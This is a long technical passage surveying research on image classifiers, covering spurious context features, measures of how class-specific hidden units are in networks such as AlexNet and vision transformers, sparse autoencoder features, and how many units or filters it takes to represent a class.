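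ConvNeXt-L, a newer convolutional network, scored 0.803 after training on the usual 1,000 classes. Training it first on a larger version of ImageNet, in which "bird feeder" is a separate class, raised the score to 0.910. A vision transformer improved from 0.850 to 0.917 with the same additional training. Even a very large network with 89.8% accuracy on ImageNet reached only 0.919. Some classes, such as "flagpole" and "bookshop", remained strongly affected after the additional training.

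These results confirm the fourth premise with real photographs. They do not measure how often networks mislabel empty feeders in general, because the researchers included a photograph only if at least two of four networks had already mislabeled it.

The decomposition also offers a partial remedy. Removing the positive contributions of the spurious directions raised the original ResNet-50's score from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8%. The gains were much smaller for the newest networks.

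### When classes share a feature

An output unit can also err because a feature it depends on responds to two things that look alike. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) found such features by mapping what GoogLeNet represents. They ran a million training images through the network and recorded the activations at one random position in each. They arranged these activations on a flat map with similar ones close together, divided the map into cells, and made an image to represent the average activations in each cell. They also estimated how much each cell raised or lowered every class score.

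Comparing the maps for two similar classes showed which features separated them. One feature that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale" resembled a baseball, apparently because red stitching looks like white teeth in a pink mouth. When the researchers pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network's classification changed to "great white shark". A larger baseball changed it to "baseball". Similarly, a feature for steam locomotives helped to identify a scuba diver's air tank.

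Noodles, by contrast, favoured "wok" over "frying pan" probably because more woks than frying pans appeared with noodles in the training photographs. A pasted patch can therefore influence the classification either by resembling the object or by showing something that often appears with it.

The researchers tried ten patches, each on 1,000 photographs. The patches changed the network's answer to the intended class in about two of five cases, or about half when the researchers used the best corner and size for each photograph. To check that the patches were not merely hiding the original object, they compared the results with those from patches of random noise. They picked the patches by hand and tested only one network, so these rates don't apply to features in general.

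### Hiding the object or swapping the background

Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, tested how five networks respond to an object's surroundings by covering the object and applying the output filters at each position in the last layer. In 24.6% to 37.9% of images, depending on the network, the correct class still had the highest score at one or more positions outside the object. For "basketball", the figure was 96% or more in several networks, probably because of the players and the court.

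When tiger sharks were covered, the share of images in which a ResNet-50 found the class somewhere in the surroundings rose from 31.6% to 50.0%. The cover itself may have caused the increase, so the result doesn't show that the sea alone suggests a shark. In a photograph of a garden spider, covering the spider changed the answer at some positions from "spider web" to "garden spider". The same change occurred when Karjauv erased the spider with an image generator and then put the cover over the empty web.

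Covering the background instead changed the share of positions on the object with the correct class by less than two percentage points in all five networks. The object is usually enough to identify the class, even where its surroundings also affect the result. This is less true of some kinds of classifier. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) examined systems that use an image generator to test which label best fits a picture. Removing the background lowered their accuracy from 91.4% to 81.3%, while an OpenCLIP model kept almost all of its accuracy, at 97.1%.

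Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, traced how a background or companion object affects a class score through the layers. They used two datasets built to contain misleading cues, Waterbirds and UrbanCars. In Waterbirds the background usually matches the kind of bird, and in UrbanCars both the background and a nearby object usually match the kind of car. For each image they made a copy without the cue, and they kept only the pairs in which removing the cue lowered the class score enough.

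They then ran both images through the network. One layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the copy and ran the remaining layers. Suppose the score is 8 with the cue and 5 without it. A replacement that lowers the score to 5.3 has undone 90% of the cue's effect, and one that lowers it only to 7.7 has undone 10%.

Replacement usually worked in early layers and failed in later ones. In 86.2% to 93.1% of pairs, depending on the collection and network, it stopped working for good at some layer, typically between 57% and 66% of the way through the network. By then, information about the cue had usually spread to other positions.

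The paper's subtitle says that classifiers keep using visual cues "after they are removed", which could mislead. The researchers kept only pairs in which removing a cue from the photograph changed the score, but removing the cue from its original location inside the network did not stop the classifier from using it. An output unit therefore receives features in which object and background are already mixed, and ignoring the positions above the background would not separate them.

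Average accuracy can hide the errors this mixing causes. On UrbanCars, ordinarily trained networks had an overall accuracy of 94.7%, but only 47.7% on the combination of car and surroundings they handled worst. Wang and Lu raised accuracy on the worst combination to 77.3% by reconstructing the activations at the cue's location before its effect became hard to remove.

### Context as real evidence

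Defenders of these networks can argue that context is real evidence and that people use it too. Neuhaus and colleagues accept this, so they count a spurious feature as harmful only if it triggers the class by itself. Some ImageNet photographs can hardly be classified without context. In the "puck" and "balance beam" classes, where cropping often leaves the object out of the picture, removing spurious features caused errors.

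Probability theory gives a measure of how much context should count. Seeing a feeder should multiply the odds of "hummingbird" against "bee" by

*p*(feeder | hummingbird) / *p*(feeder | bee).

If feeders appear in 15% of hummingbird photographs and, to invent a figure, 0.1% of bee photographs, a visible feeder should raise the odds of a hummingbird over a bee 150-fold. But when a camera is pointed at a feeder, every picture contains one, whatever animal is there. The ratio is then 1, and the feeder gives no information about the animal, yet it still strongly raises the hummingbird score of a network trained on the first set of photographs.

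The reply therefore holds when the object and its surroundings appear together as often in new photographs as in training, especially if the object is small or hidden. It also partly justifies the label "hummingbird" for empty feeders, because the network must choose one of 1,000 labels and "hummingbird" may be the best guess when none of them fits. It does not justify that label for the bees, because the correct label was available and the animal was in plain view.

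Even where the reply holds, it justifies the network's answer without showing that the output unit encodes the object.

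## How specific hidden units are to one class

Different measures give very different estimates of how class-specific AlexNet's hidden units are. Gale and colleagues tested 2,239 of the 4,096 units in fc7. On one widely used index, 1,487 of them scored above 0.9 out of 1, but on another measure only 14 did. None of the tested units perfectly separated one class from all the others.

### What each measure counts

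Only 14 units did well on precision, the fraction of a unit's 60 most strongly activating images that belong to one class. If 45 of the 60 belong to one class, precision is 0.75. The calculation ignores all other images. ImageNet has up to 1,300 training photographs per class, so a unit could have perfect precision and still miss more than 95% of its class.

The measure that favoured 1,487 units is the class selectivity index,

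(μ<sub>A</sub> − μ<sub>¬A</sub>) / (μ<sub>A</sub> + μ<sub>¬A</sub>),

where μ<sub>A</sub> is the unit's mean activation for images of class A and μ<sub>¬A</sub> is its mean for all other images. An index of 0.9 means that the first average is 19 times the second. That sounds impressive, but many hidden units have zero activation for most images, which keeps the second average low whatever the unit responds to.

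Gale and colleagues constructed cases in which the index is misleadingly high or low. A unit that responds to only one image in the collection has an index of 1 for that image's class. A unit with an activation of 0.9 for every image of one class and 0.8 for all other images separates the class perfectly, but its index is only 0.06. The index can also be high for unrelated classes at once. Unit 0 in fc7 had an index of 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, although orangutans were the most common class among the images that activated it most strongly. Across the sampled fc7 units, the index averaged 0.848 for the top class and 0.831 for the second.

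Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, count classes instead. They take the *N* images that activate a unit most and find *M*, the smallest number of classes that accounts for a chosen share of the activation in those images. Their index is

(*N* − *M*) / (*N* − 1).

They set *N* to 100 and the share to 100%, so *M* is the number of different classes among the 100 images. The index is then 1 for one class, 80/99 (about 0.81) for 20 classes, and 0 for 100 classes. A unit with 81 images of one class and one image from each of 19 others gets the same index as a unit with five images from each of 20 classes. Like precision among the strongest images, the index also leaves out the rest of the collection.

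The localist test takes all images into account and requires a unit to separate one class perfectly from everything else, so a single mislabelled photograph can make a unit fail. Recall at perfect precision gives a graded score instead of a pass or fail. It is the share of images in the class that activate the unit more than any image from another class does, and a score of 1 means perfect separation. One stray image with a high activation can still reduce the score to almost zero, so Gale and colleagues also calculated recall with 5% of errors allowed.

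Informedness is less sensitive to stray images. For a given class and activation threshold, it is

recall + specificity − 1,

where specificity is the share of images from other classes that fall below the threshold. This equals recall minus the share of other images above the threshold. Gale and colleagues tried every class and threshold for each unit and kept the highest value. Informedness gives 1% of the class the same weight as 1% of all other images, even though the other images are hundreds of times more numerous.

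### A Monarch butterfly unit

Unit 1199 in fc6 shows how much the measures can differ. Gale and colleagues ran AlexNet on about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs and analysed the 721,536 that it classified correctly, including 1,241 of Monarch butterflies. The table gives the unit's results for that class. Its range for the index of Rafegas and colleagues and its upper limit for recall follow from other published figures.

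| Measure | Unit 1199 in fc6 |
|---|---|
| Precision among the 60 strongest images | 0.98 |
| Class selectivity index | 0.92 |
| Index of Rafegas and colleagues | 0.95 to 0.99 |
| Maximum informedness | 0.82 |
| Recall at perfect precision | at most 0.05 |
| Precision at the threshold of maximum informedness | about 0.01 |
| Perfect separation | no |

Of the 60 images that activate the unit most, 59 are Monarchs, but these are only 4.8% of the 1,241 Monarch images. The other Monarchs are spread over the whole range of activations. Their average activation is 39.2 and their maximum is 95, and 72 of them do not activate the unit.

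The selectivity index is high mainly because about 83% of all images leave the unit at zero. An index of 0.92 with a Monarch average of 39.2 implies an average of about 1.6 for all other images. The other images that do activate the unit must average about 10. Monarchs clearly activate the unit more than most things do, but many individual Monarchs activate it less than many other images do.

### Why a rare class produces mostly false alarms

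A unit can have an informedness of 0.82 and a precision of about 0.01 at the same threshold because Monarchs are rare. For example, if 92% of the Monarchs and 10% of the other images are above a threshold, the informedness is 0.82. That is about 1,142 of the 1,241 Monarchs and about 72,030 of the 720,295 other images, so only 1.6% of the images above the threshold are Monarchs.

In general, if a class makes up a share π of all images, and the threshold lets through a share *r* of the class and a share *f* of everything else, the share of false alarms among the images above the threshold is

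(1 − π)*f* / [(1 − π)*f* + π*r*].

With 1,000 equally common classes, each class makes up 0.1% of the images (π = 0.001). If a unit responds to every image in its class and to just 1% of other images, 91% of its responses are still false alarms. For hits to equal false alarms, it could respond to only about one in 1,000 of the other images.

Gale and colleagues define the "false alarm rate" as the share of other-class images that are above the threshold, which is *f*. But the figures they report are the share of above-threshold images that do not belong to the class, and the term has that second meaning here. At the threshold of maximum informedness, the rate was at least 96% for every unit they sampled. It was above 99% even for the unit with the highest informedness (0.91), which also responded to Monarchs.

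The paper's false alarm rate for unit 1199 is also above 99%, but its other figures imply a slightly lower rate. Since 72 Monarchs have zero activation, recall at any threshold above zero is at most 94.2%. With an informedness of 0.82, at most 12.2% of other images are above the threshold, so the false alarm rate is at most 98.7%. The difference does not affect the paper's conclusion.

The choice of threshold matters, however. Maximising informedness does not account for how rare a class is, so it tends to give low thresholds that catch most of the class along with many other images. Raising unit 1199's threshold until only 60 images remain above it cuts the false alarm rate to 2% but misses 95% of the Monarchs.

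A unit with many false alarms can still provide useful evidence. In the example with 92% and 10%, an activation above the threshold multiplies the odds of a Monarch by 9.2, from about 1 in 580 to 1 in 63. This unit alone is far from enough to identify a Monarch, but a later layer could combine its evidence with evidence from other units.

### The other units in AlexNet

Gale and colleagues sampled 233 units in conv5, 2,738 in fc6 and 2,239 in fc7. The highest recall at perfect precision was 8%, for unit 255 in fc7, another unit that responds to Monarchs. Its precision among the 60 images that activated it most was 0.97, but at least one image of something else activated it more strongly than 92% of the Monarch images did.

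The hidden units with the highest selectivity indexes had low precision. Unit 31 in fc7 had the highest index of any hidden unit, 0.94, but only 11 of its 100 strongest images came from the class for which it had that index. For unit 582 in fc6, with an index of 0.93, only one did. The output unit with the highest index, 0.991, had a precision of 1. Across the hidden units, precision and the selectivity index had a correlation of 0.38, and each had a correlation of about 0.15 with maximum informedness. Two studies can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same network if they use different measures.

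The test probably overstated how class-specific the units are, because it left out all the photographs that AlexNet misclassified. It also left out a third of fc6 and almost half of fc7, but a perfect detector among those units seems unlikely, since none of the more than 5,000 tested units was one and the highest recall was 8%.

### How selectivity changes with depth

Rafegas and colleagues applied their index to VGG-M, a network much like AlexNet, with five convolutional and two hidden fully connected layers. The first layers had almost no class-selective units. In the third layer, about 5% of units were fairly selective, and a few had an index close to 1. By the fifth, more than half had an index above 0.6, which means their 100 strongest images came from about 40 classes or fewer. For about 20% of the units in that layer, those images came from fewer than 20 classes.

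This pattern broadly supports the popular account. But most units in the fifth layer still responded strongly to many classes, and the researchers also found exceptions early in the network. One unit in the second layer was highly selective for digital clocks, and one in the third for cardoons. A unit in the second layer receives input from a patch only 27 pixels wide, which is too small to show most clocks, so the clock unit presumably responds to a detail such as the glowing bars of the digits. A unit can therefore be selective for a class by responding to a distinctive detail, without representing the whole object.

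Rafegas and colleagues speculate that units with a high index may belong to a localist code. The index can't establish this. Unit 1199, for example, would score at least 0.95, even though most Monarch images fall far outside the set that activates it most strongly.

In AlexNet, the average selectivity index rose from 0.491 in conv5, the last convolutional layer, to 0.844 in fc6, the first fully connected layer, and barely changed in fc7. The increase may partly reflect how often units in the fully connected layers output zero rather than how well they distinguish classes.

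A layer's depth also affects how its selectivity changes during training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that average selectivity in a 50-layer ResNet rose sharply in every group of layers during the first pass through ImageNet. Over the next three to five passes, it fell in the earlier groups but stayed high in the last. Class selectivity evidently does not emerge only after networks have learned simpler features.

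### What counts as an object detector

Some researchers call hidden units object detectors. Gale and colleagues think the name is undeserved, and the disagreement is partly about what standard a unit should have to meet. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) showed workers the 60 images that most activated a unit, cropped to the region it responded to. The workers named what the images had in common and marked those that did not fit. A unit's precision was the share of images that fit, and only units above 75% counted. About 60% of the units in each layer passed, although in early layers the common theme was more often a colour or a simple pattern than an object.

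One study compared two networks with AlexNet's design, one trained on ImageNet and the other on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. In the last convolutional layer of the ImageNet network, 15 units responded to dogs. In the same layer, the scene network had 15 units for buildings, nine for people and six for lamps, each for a particular type.

The best argument for calling such units detectors comes from the scene network, because it was trained without object labels. Zhou and colleagues tested its units on a separate set of images in which people had labeled every object. They calculated average precision, which averages a unit's precision over all levels of recall and so penalizes missed objects as well as false alarms. It was 81.1% for beds, but only 36.2% for sofas and 12.7% for wardrobes.

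The scene network's classes are places, however, so a bed unit detects one of the things that help the network recognize a bedroom, not the bedroom class itself. Zhou and colleagues found that the number of units for an object had a correlation of 0.84 with how often that object was the most useful one for identifying a type of scene. Their results are good evidence that hidden units can detect the parts that make up a class, but much weaker evidence that they detect the classes themselves.

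The two groups also counted different images as correct. Workers could choose any theme, so a unit that responded to 15 breeds of dog could have a precision of 100%. Gale and colleagues counted only images from a single ImageNet class, so such a unit would score low. Unit 1199 would still have low precision if all butterflies counted, though. ImageNet's few other butterfly classes contain at most a few thousand photographs in total, while the unit probably has tens of thousands of false alarms at the threshold of maximum informedness.

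Gale and colleagues then tested units that Network Dissection had matched with buses in GoogLeNet and VGG-16. That method accepts a match when the pixels shared by a unit's active region and the marked object make up more than 4% of all the pixels the two cover. They measured the responses of 49 such units to 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which were of buses. No unit had more than 58 buses among the 100 images that activated it most strongly, and several had none. In one VGG-16 unit, 99% of the bus photographs produced some activation, but so did 49% of the other photographs.

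These results may understate how well the units detect buses, because ImageNet gives each photograph only one label, and a street scene containing a bus may be labeled as something else. *SPARC* (2025), which compares features across networks, makes a similar point about incomplete labels. Label purity, whether high or low, does not prove how well a unit detects a concept.

Gale and colleagues concede that the dispute is ultimately about terminology. A strict definition would require perfect recall and specificity, while a more moderate one would require more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms at some threshold. They consider 8% recall at perfect precision too low for the name. Their published measures do not quite establish whether any unit meets the moderate standard, because they cover only very high thresholds with few errors and the low thresholds that maximize informedness.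 A unit might do better at a threshold in between.

Describing unit 1199's activations is more informative than naming the unit. The images that activate it most strongly nearly always show a Monarch, images with zero activation are very unlikely to show one, and activations in between are ambiguous.

### Hidden units in vision transformers

Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which cut a photograph into patches and can combine information from all of them in every layer. Each layer contains a small block of fully connected units, so these networks have such units at every depth. The design does not force early layers to detect simple features.

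In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) examined four vision transformers with 12 layers each. They used an automatic method to label each unit with whichever of 20,000 common English words best described the images that activated it most. Colour words were the largest group in the first layer, where 19 units of one network were labelled "green". Words for objects, animals and plants dominated the last layers, and the number of different words roughly doubled from early to late layers. A 50-layer ResNet showed a similar progression.

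The labels are only a rough guide to class specificity. Dorszewski and colleagues kept only labels with an above-average match, which left 300 to 350 labelled units out of 768 in a typical layer. Each label also describes only the images that activate a unit most strongly, so it has the same weakness as precision among the top 60. *ReMem* (2025) describes the most influential units near the top of a vision transformer as highly predictive of the class label, but bases this on example images.

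Zhang (2026) ran a stronger test in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, using DeiT-III, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. For each class tested, Zhang selected the 50 units in the last layer with the largest estimated effect on the class score. Zhang then measured how often a random image of the class activated a unit more than a random image of something else, reversing the comparison for units that respond less to the class than to other images. The average was 0.853, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

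These units were the most likely to be class-specific, yet they still fell well short of perfect separation. For a unit that favours its class, 0.853 means that, on average, about 147 of every 1,000 images from other classes would rank above an image of the class. With a thousand classes, false alarms would again far outnumber hits.

Zhang also used entropy to measure how a unit's activation is spread over classes. Entropy is 0 if all the activation falls on one class and 6.91 if it is the same for all 1,000. The average was 3.23, the value for an even spread over about 25 classes. The true spread is probably wider, because half the test images came from the class in question.

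Further training on the same labels lowered the average separation from 0.853 to 0.773, while accuracy fell only from 83.7% to 81.6%. The units' class specificity therefore depends on details of training that hardly affect accuracy.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

Hidden units may look unspecific because each of them mixes several concepts. If so, the network could still represent a class cleanly as a combination of units. Researchers look for such combinations with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that they train on the activations of a finished network. From a list of activations **x**, the autoencoder calculates a much longer list of features,

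**a** = max(0, **W**(**x** − **b**) + **c**),

and in a common version keeps only the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero. It then tries to rebuild **x** from what remains. Training adjusts the weights **W**, the constants **b** and **c**, and the weights used for rebuilding to make the error as small as possible. Because only a few features can be active at a time, each tends to specialize. The features are not units of the original network, and the training doesn't use class labels.

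Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) tested whether autoencoder features respond to more uniform sets of images than ordinary units do, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. They scored each unit or feature by the average similarity between pairs of images, giving more weight to pairs that activated it strongly. In CLIP, the highest score for an ordinary unit was 0.01, while the best autoencoder features scored between 0.57 and 1.00. People who compared two sets of images agreed with the score 79% of the time, and 93.5% when the scores were far apart.

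The contrast is real, but the scores probably exaggerate it. An ordinary unit in these layers has some activation for almost every image, so its score averages over a vast number of pairs of unrelated images. A score of 1.00 requires nearly identical images, so a feature with that score may respond only to near-duplicates, or only to close-ups of koalas, and miss most other photographs of the class.

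In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) trained autoencoders with 8,192 features on three vision transformers. They used class labels to measure each feature's class purity, the share of the images activating it that come from the most common class among them. This is the feature's precision for that class with the activation threshold at zero.

| Network | 32 active features | 64 active features | 128 active features |
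|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 22.0% | 15.0% | 10.3% |
| SigLIP2 | 28.5% | 24.0% | 18.8% |
| Transformer trained on labels | 24.4% | 12.7% | 6.5% |

On average, at least seven in ten of the images that activate a feature come from outside its main class. With 32 active features, giving strong activations more weight raised purity to between 29% and 42%. Jacquier and colleagues also penalized the activations that the autoencoder discards, which raised purity from 24.4% to 38.4% for the transformer trained on labels, again with 32 active features.

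Much of the low purity follows from the numbers of features, classes and images. With 8,192 features and 1,000 classes, there are about eight features per class. If each feature responded to only one class, an image could activate about eight on average, but these autoencoders activate at least 32, so most features must respond to several classes. With 32 active features per image and 50,000 test images, the average feature is active for 195 images. Each class has only 50 images, so a feature that active can have a purity of at most 26%. The corresponding limits for 64 and 128 active features are 13% and 6%, almost exactly the averages for the transformer trained on labels. Less active features can be purer, so these are not strict limits on the averages, but low purity does not show that the features are muddled.

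Some features shared by several classes represent categories that people recognize. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on every layer of a 40-layer DINOv2 network. In layer 24, most features responded either to a single class or to many dissimilar ones. Ninety features in layer 36 each responded to all the classes in a natural group, such as whales, warships, woodwind instruments, or sharks and rays, and to no other classes. A feature for sharks and rays would fail every test of class specificity, even though the category is a natural one. Such features are rare. Across all layers, only 479 of 491,520 features covered more than 99% of a group, compared with none of the network's 61,440 original units.

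In DeiT-III, Zhang found that ordinary units separated classes better than autoencoder features, with an average score of 0.853 against 0.687. The difference may partly reflect how the two were selected. Zhang chose the units for their effect on the class score and the features for their average activation on images of the class, which can also select features that are active on almost every image. The measure may also penalize rarely active features. A feature that responds to 40% of the images in its class and to no others scores only 0.7, because the other 60% tie at zero with all the images from other classes.

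Autoencoder features look most class-specific when there are few classes. *SALVE* (2025) reports features in both a ResNet and a vision transformer that activate much more strongly, on average, for one class, such as churches or English springer spaniels. Averages can hide missed images and false alarms, just as the selectivity index does. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) uses a stricter measure, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 only when both are perfect. On a set of ten ImageNet classes, one type of autoencoder had individual features with an F1 score of 1 for tench, English springer spaniel, French horn and gas pump.

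Those features pass the test that every sampled unit in AlexNet failed, but the test is far easier to pass with ten classes. If a unit responds to 92% of images from its class and 10% of images from other classes, its precision is about 51% with ten equally common classes and less than 1% with 1,000.

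## How many hidden units it takes to carry a class

About 40 hidden units from one of AlexNet's late layers are usually enough to recognize a class almost as well as the whole layer can. A single unit seldom comes close. The units in such a group usually help recognize other classes too, so a class that needs few units may still have none specific to it.

A small group of units can carry a class because each unit's evidence multiplies the odds. In the earlier Monarch butterfly example, one active unit multiplied the odds of a Monarch by 9.2 but left them at 1 in 63. If three such units gave independent evidence, a photograph that activated all of them would be slightly more likely than not to show a Monarch. A fourth would raise the odds to about 12 to 1. Real units often respond to the same things, so a class needs more of them than this calculation suggests.

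### Counting filters in conv5

In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) counted how many filters a class needs. They showed an AlexNet trained on ImageNet objects from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of photographs with labelled boxes around 20 kinds of object. For each object, they kept only the largest value in each of conv5's 256 response maps. This loses little information about the class, as it lowered the ImageNet accuracy of a classifier that used conv5 only from 43.2% to 41.5%.

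They first measured the average precision of each filter alone and found filters resembling grandmother cells for only a few classes, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats. For most classes, even the best filters lost much of their precision at modest recall.

They then tested groups of filters, using the same procedure for each class:

1. Train a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum as an output unit does, on all 256 filters.
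2. Rank the filters by the size of their weights, ignoring the sign.
3. Train new classifiers on the top filter alone, the top two, the top three, the top five and so on, up to all 256.
4. Find the smallest group that reaches 50% or 90% of the average precision of the full set.

The table shows the results for six classes, before and after further training on the PASCAL objects (fine-tuning).

| Class | 50%, ImageNet training only | 90%, ImageNet training only | 50%, fine-tuned | 90%, fine-tuned |
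|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 | 1 | 10 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 35 | 1 | 30 |
| Bus | 10 | 40 | 5 | 35 |
| Cow | 15 | 100 | 10 | 50 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 | 15 | 80 |
| Median of all 20 classes | 10 | 40 | 5 | 35 |

The result for people is weaker evidence for a grandmother cell than it seems, because half of the full performance is easy to reach for a common class. A filter that responded at random would have an average precision equal to the class's share of the objects, and people are by far the most common class in PASCAL VOC.

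The other numbers are upper limits. Agrawal and colleagues ranked the filters only once, so a better choice of filters might reach the same performance with fewer. They also tried only 17 group sizes, with nothing between 80 and 100, so the number for cows, reported as 100, could be anywhere from 81 to 100.

### The same count in fc7

The paper's supplement repeats the test for fc7, the last hidden layer. In the network trained only on ImageNet, one unit was enough to reach half of the full performance for 7 of the 20 classes, and the median number needed was two. Reaching 90% took between 8 and 40 units, with a median of 36. Eight classes are listed at exactly 40, which may reflect the group sizes tested.

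fc7 therefore needs far fewer units than conv5 for a rough answer but nearly as many for a good one. Since fc7 has 16 times as many units, it is also more likely to contain, by chance, a unit that works well for any given class.

After fine-tuning, one fc7 unit reached half of the full performance for 18 of the 20 classes, and the median number of units needed to reach 90% fell from 36 to between seven and eight. Agrawal and colleagues write that a single filter is enough for half the performance in most classes, but this is true only of the fine-tuned network.

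The number of classes probably explains much of this change. ImageNet training has to fit 1,000 classes into 4,096 units, while fine-tuning adapts the same units to 20. In another test, fine-tuning noticeably changed class selectivity only in fc6 and fc7. Fine-tuning those two layers alone detected objects in photographs almost as well as fine-tuning the whole network, with a mean average precision of 53.3% compared with 54.1% for the whole network.

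### Which units are active

Agrawal and colleagues tested whether a class depends on how strongly each unit in a group responds or only on which units respond. They replaced every positive activation with 1, left the zeros alone, and trained classifiers on the result, this time using whole photographs. With fc7, the mean average precision over the 20 classes fell only from 74.1% to 73.7%. With fc6 it fell from 71.7% to 71.5%, and with conv5 from 65.6% to 60.8%.

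The pattern of active and inactive units therefore carries nearly all the information that fc7 gives a classifier about these classes. On average, about 22% of the layer's units are active, or roughly 880 of 4,096. A single unit reduced to on or off can only divide photographs into two sets, and many hidden units respond at least weakly to a large share of images outside the class they respond to most strongly, but the pattern over many units can still be distinctive.

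Newer networks also have many active units, though the count depends heavily on the layer. In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) counted the channels (convolutional units) whose average activation over the image exceeded 0.001. Most classes activated fewer than 20 channels on average in the last convolution of DenseNet-201, compared with several hundred in VGG-19, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt. Williamson and colleagues conclude that this DenseNet layer represents each class with a small, selective set of features.

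A simpler explanation is the width of the layer. Each block of a DenseNet adds a few channels to those from earlier layers, and this last convolution produces only 32, so no image could activate several hundred. When the researchers counted again in the layer that combines all 1,920 channels just before the output, about 1,050 were active. These counts also include channels that have no effect on the class score, so they don't show how many units a class needs.

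### Filters that several classes share

To see whether classes share filters, Agrawal and colleagues listed the 50 most discriminative conv5 filters for each class and compared the lists. Two random lists would share 19.5% of their filters on average. The researchers report little overlap between classes, though related classes were more likely to share filters.

Twenty lists of 50 filters have 1,000 places in total, but there are only 256 filters, so each filter appears on about four lists on average. This means that two lists must share at least 15% of their filters on average, however the network works. Little overlap between the lists is therefore not evidence that each class has its own filters.

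In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) studied sharing for a much wider range of concepts. They used more than 60,000 images in which people had marked about 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures, colours and scenes. For each concept, they trained one weighted combination of filters to detect whether it was present in an image and another to mark the pixels it covered, then compared these combinations with the best single filter.

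In AlexNet's conv5, the combination of filters did at least as well as the best single filter at detecting 88.1% of concepts and at marking the pixels of 75.7%. Many of the exceptions probably come from having too few examples, since 103 of the 133 concepts that a single filter detected better had at most 20 training images.

The number of filters needed was similar to that in the PASCAL tests. Detection stopped improving by about 50 filters for most kinds of concept and by about 15 for scenes. Marking the pixels of objects worked best with 16 filters, and marking colours with 128. Even the best filter for dogs marked none of the right pixels in many photographs of dogs.

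Fong and Vedaldi also found filters that responded to several concepts. One conv5 filter responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. The filter weights for dogs and cats were similar, with a cosine of 0.81, where 1 would mean the filters were weighted in the same proportions for both. A classifier can use such filters to narrow an image down to a group of similar animals, but it needs other filters to tell those animals apart.

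Training on class labels seems to make single filters more useful, perhaps by concentrating a concept in fewer of them. Combining filters improved the marking of pixels two- to fourfold in networks trained on labels, and five- to sixfold in networks trained without them.

A shared filter can respond to different things in different classes. In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) found a filter that responded to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats. They fine-tuned AlexNet to detect objects and examined all 256 of its conv5 filters for 16 classes. For each filter and class, an annotator looked at the ten objects that most activated the filter and judged whether at least seven of the highlighted areas showed the same thing.

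On average, only 7% of the filters, or about 18, responded consistently to a part of a given class. Another 3% responded to backgrounds, and 10% to other things such as colours, textures or several parts together. For most filters, the annotators found no common theme. The test was lenient because it used only the strongest responses.

Filters that respond to parts are more common among those that matter most for a class. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues switched off one filter at a time and measured how much the class score fell. About nine filters per class clearly stood out, and 40% of those responded to a part. Across the 16 classes, 105 different filters stood out for at least one class. If no classes had shared any, there would have been about 144, so most probably stood out for only one class. This is stronger evidence of specialization than the other counts, but a filter can contribute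 to many more classes without standing out.

### Output layers that use few features per class

An output layer can also limit how many features each class uses. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept the features of a trained ResNet-50 fixed and fitted a new output layer with an added penalty on its weights **w**:

λ[(1 − α)‖**w**‖²/2 + α‖**w**‖<sub>1</sub>],

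where ‖**w**‖<sub>1</sub> is the sum of the weights' absolute values, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α sets the balance between its two terms. The squared term pulls hardest on large weights and hardly at all on weights near zero. The absolute values pull equally hard on weights of any size, so a weight that does little to improve predictions goes all the way to zero.

When each class used only about 20 to 30 of the 2,048 features, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.0% to 72.2%. To see how much the most important features contributed, the researchers then tested the model using only the ten features with the largest weights for each class, and again using only the remaining features. The table shows the percentage of images labelled correctly.

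| Features used | Ordinary output layer | Sparse output layer |
|---|---|---|
| All | 74.0 | 72.2 |
| Ten with the largest weights | 58.5 | 69.8 |
| All except those ten | 55.2 | 10.8 |

The ordinary output layer still labelled more than half of the images correctly without its ten main features for each class. Information about a class is therefore spread over many more features than are needed to identify it. The sparse layer shows that a small group of features is enough, but not that an ordinary network relies on such a group.

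The number can be even lower if the features adapt to the limit. In *QPM* (2025), Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues describe a network that uses five features per class, chosen from a total of 50. They build it in three steps:

1. They measure how well each feature of an ordinary network correlates with each class.
2. An optimization program selects 50 features and assigns five to each class. It favours features that correlate well with their classes and differ from one another, and no two classes may have the same five.
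3. They keep the assignment fixed and retrain the layers below, so that the features adapt to their classes.

A class score is then the sum of five features, with no negative weights and no bias. A later version, *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025), also makes many pairs of similar classes share four of their five features. The table compares these networks with an ordinary ResNet-50 and with Wong and colleagues' method, limited to five features per class. The last three columns show the percentage of images labelled correctly for 200 bird species, 196 car models and ImageNet.

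| Output layer | Features per class | Total features for ImageNet | Birds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2,048 | 2,048 | 86.6 | 92.1 | 76.1 |
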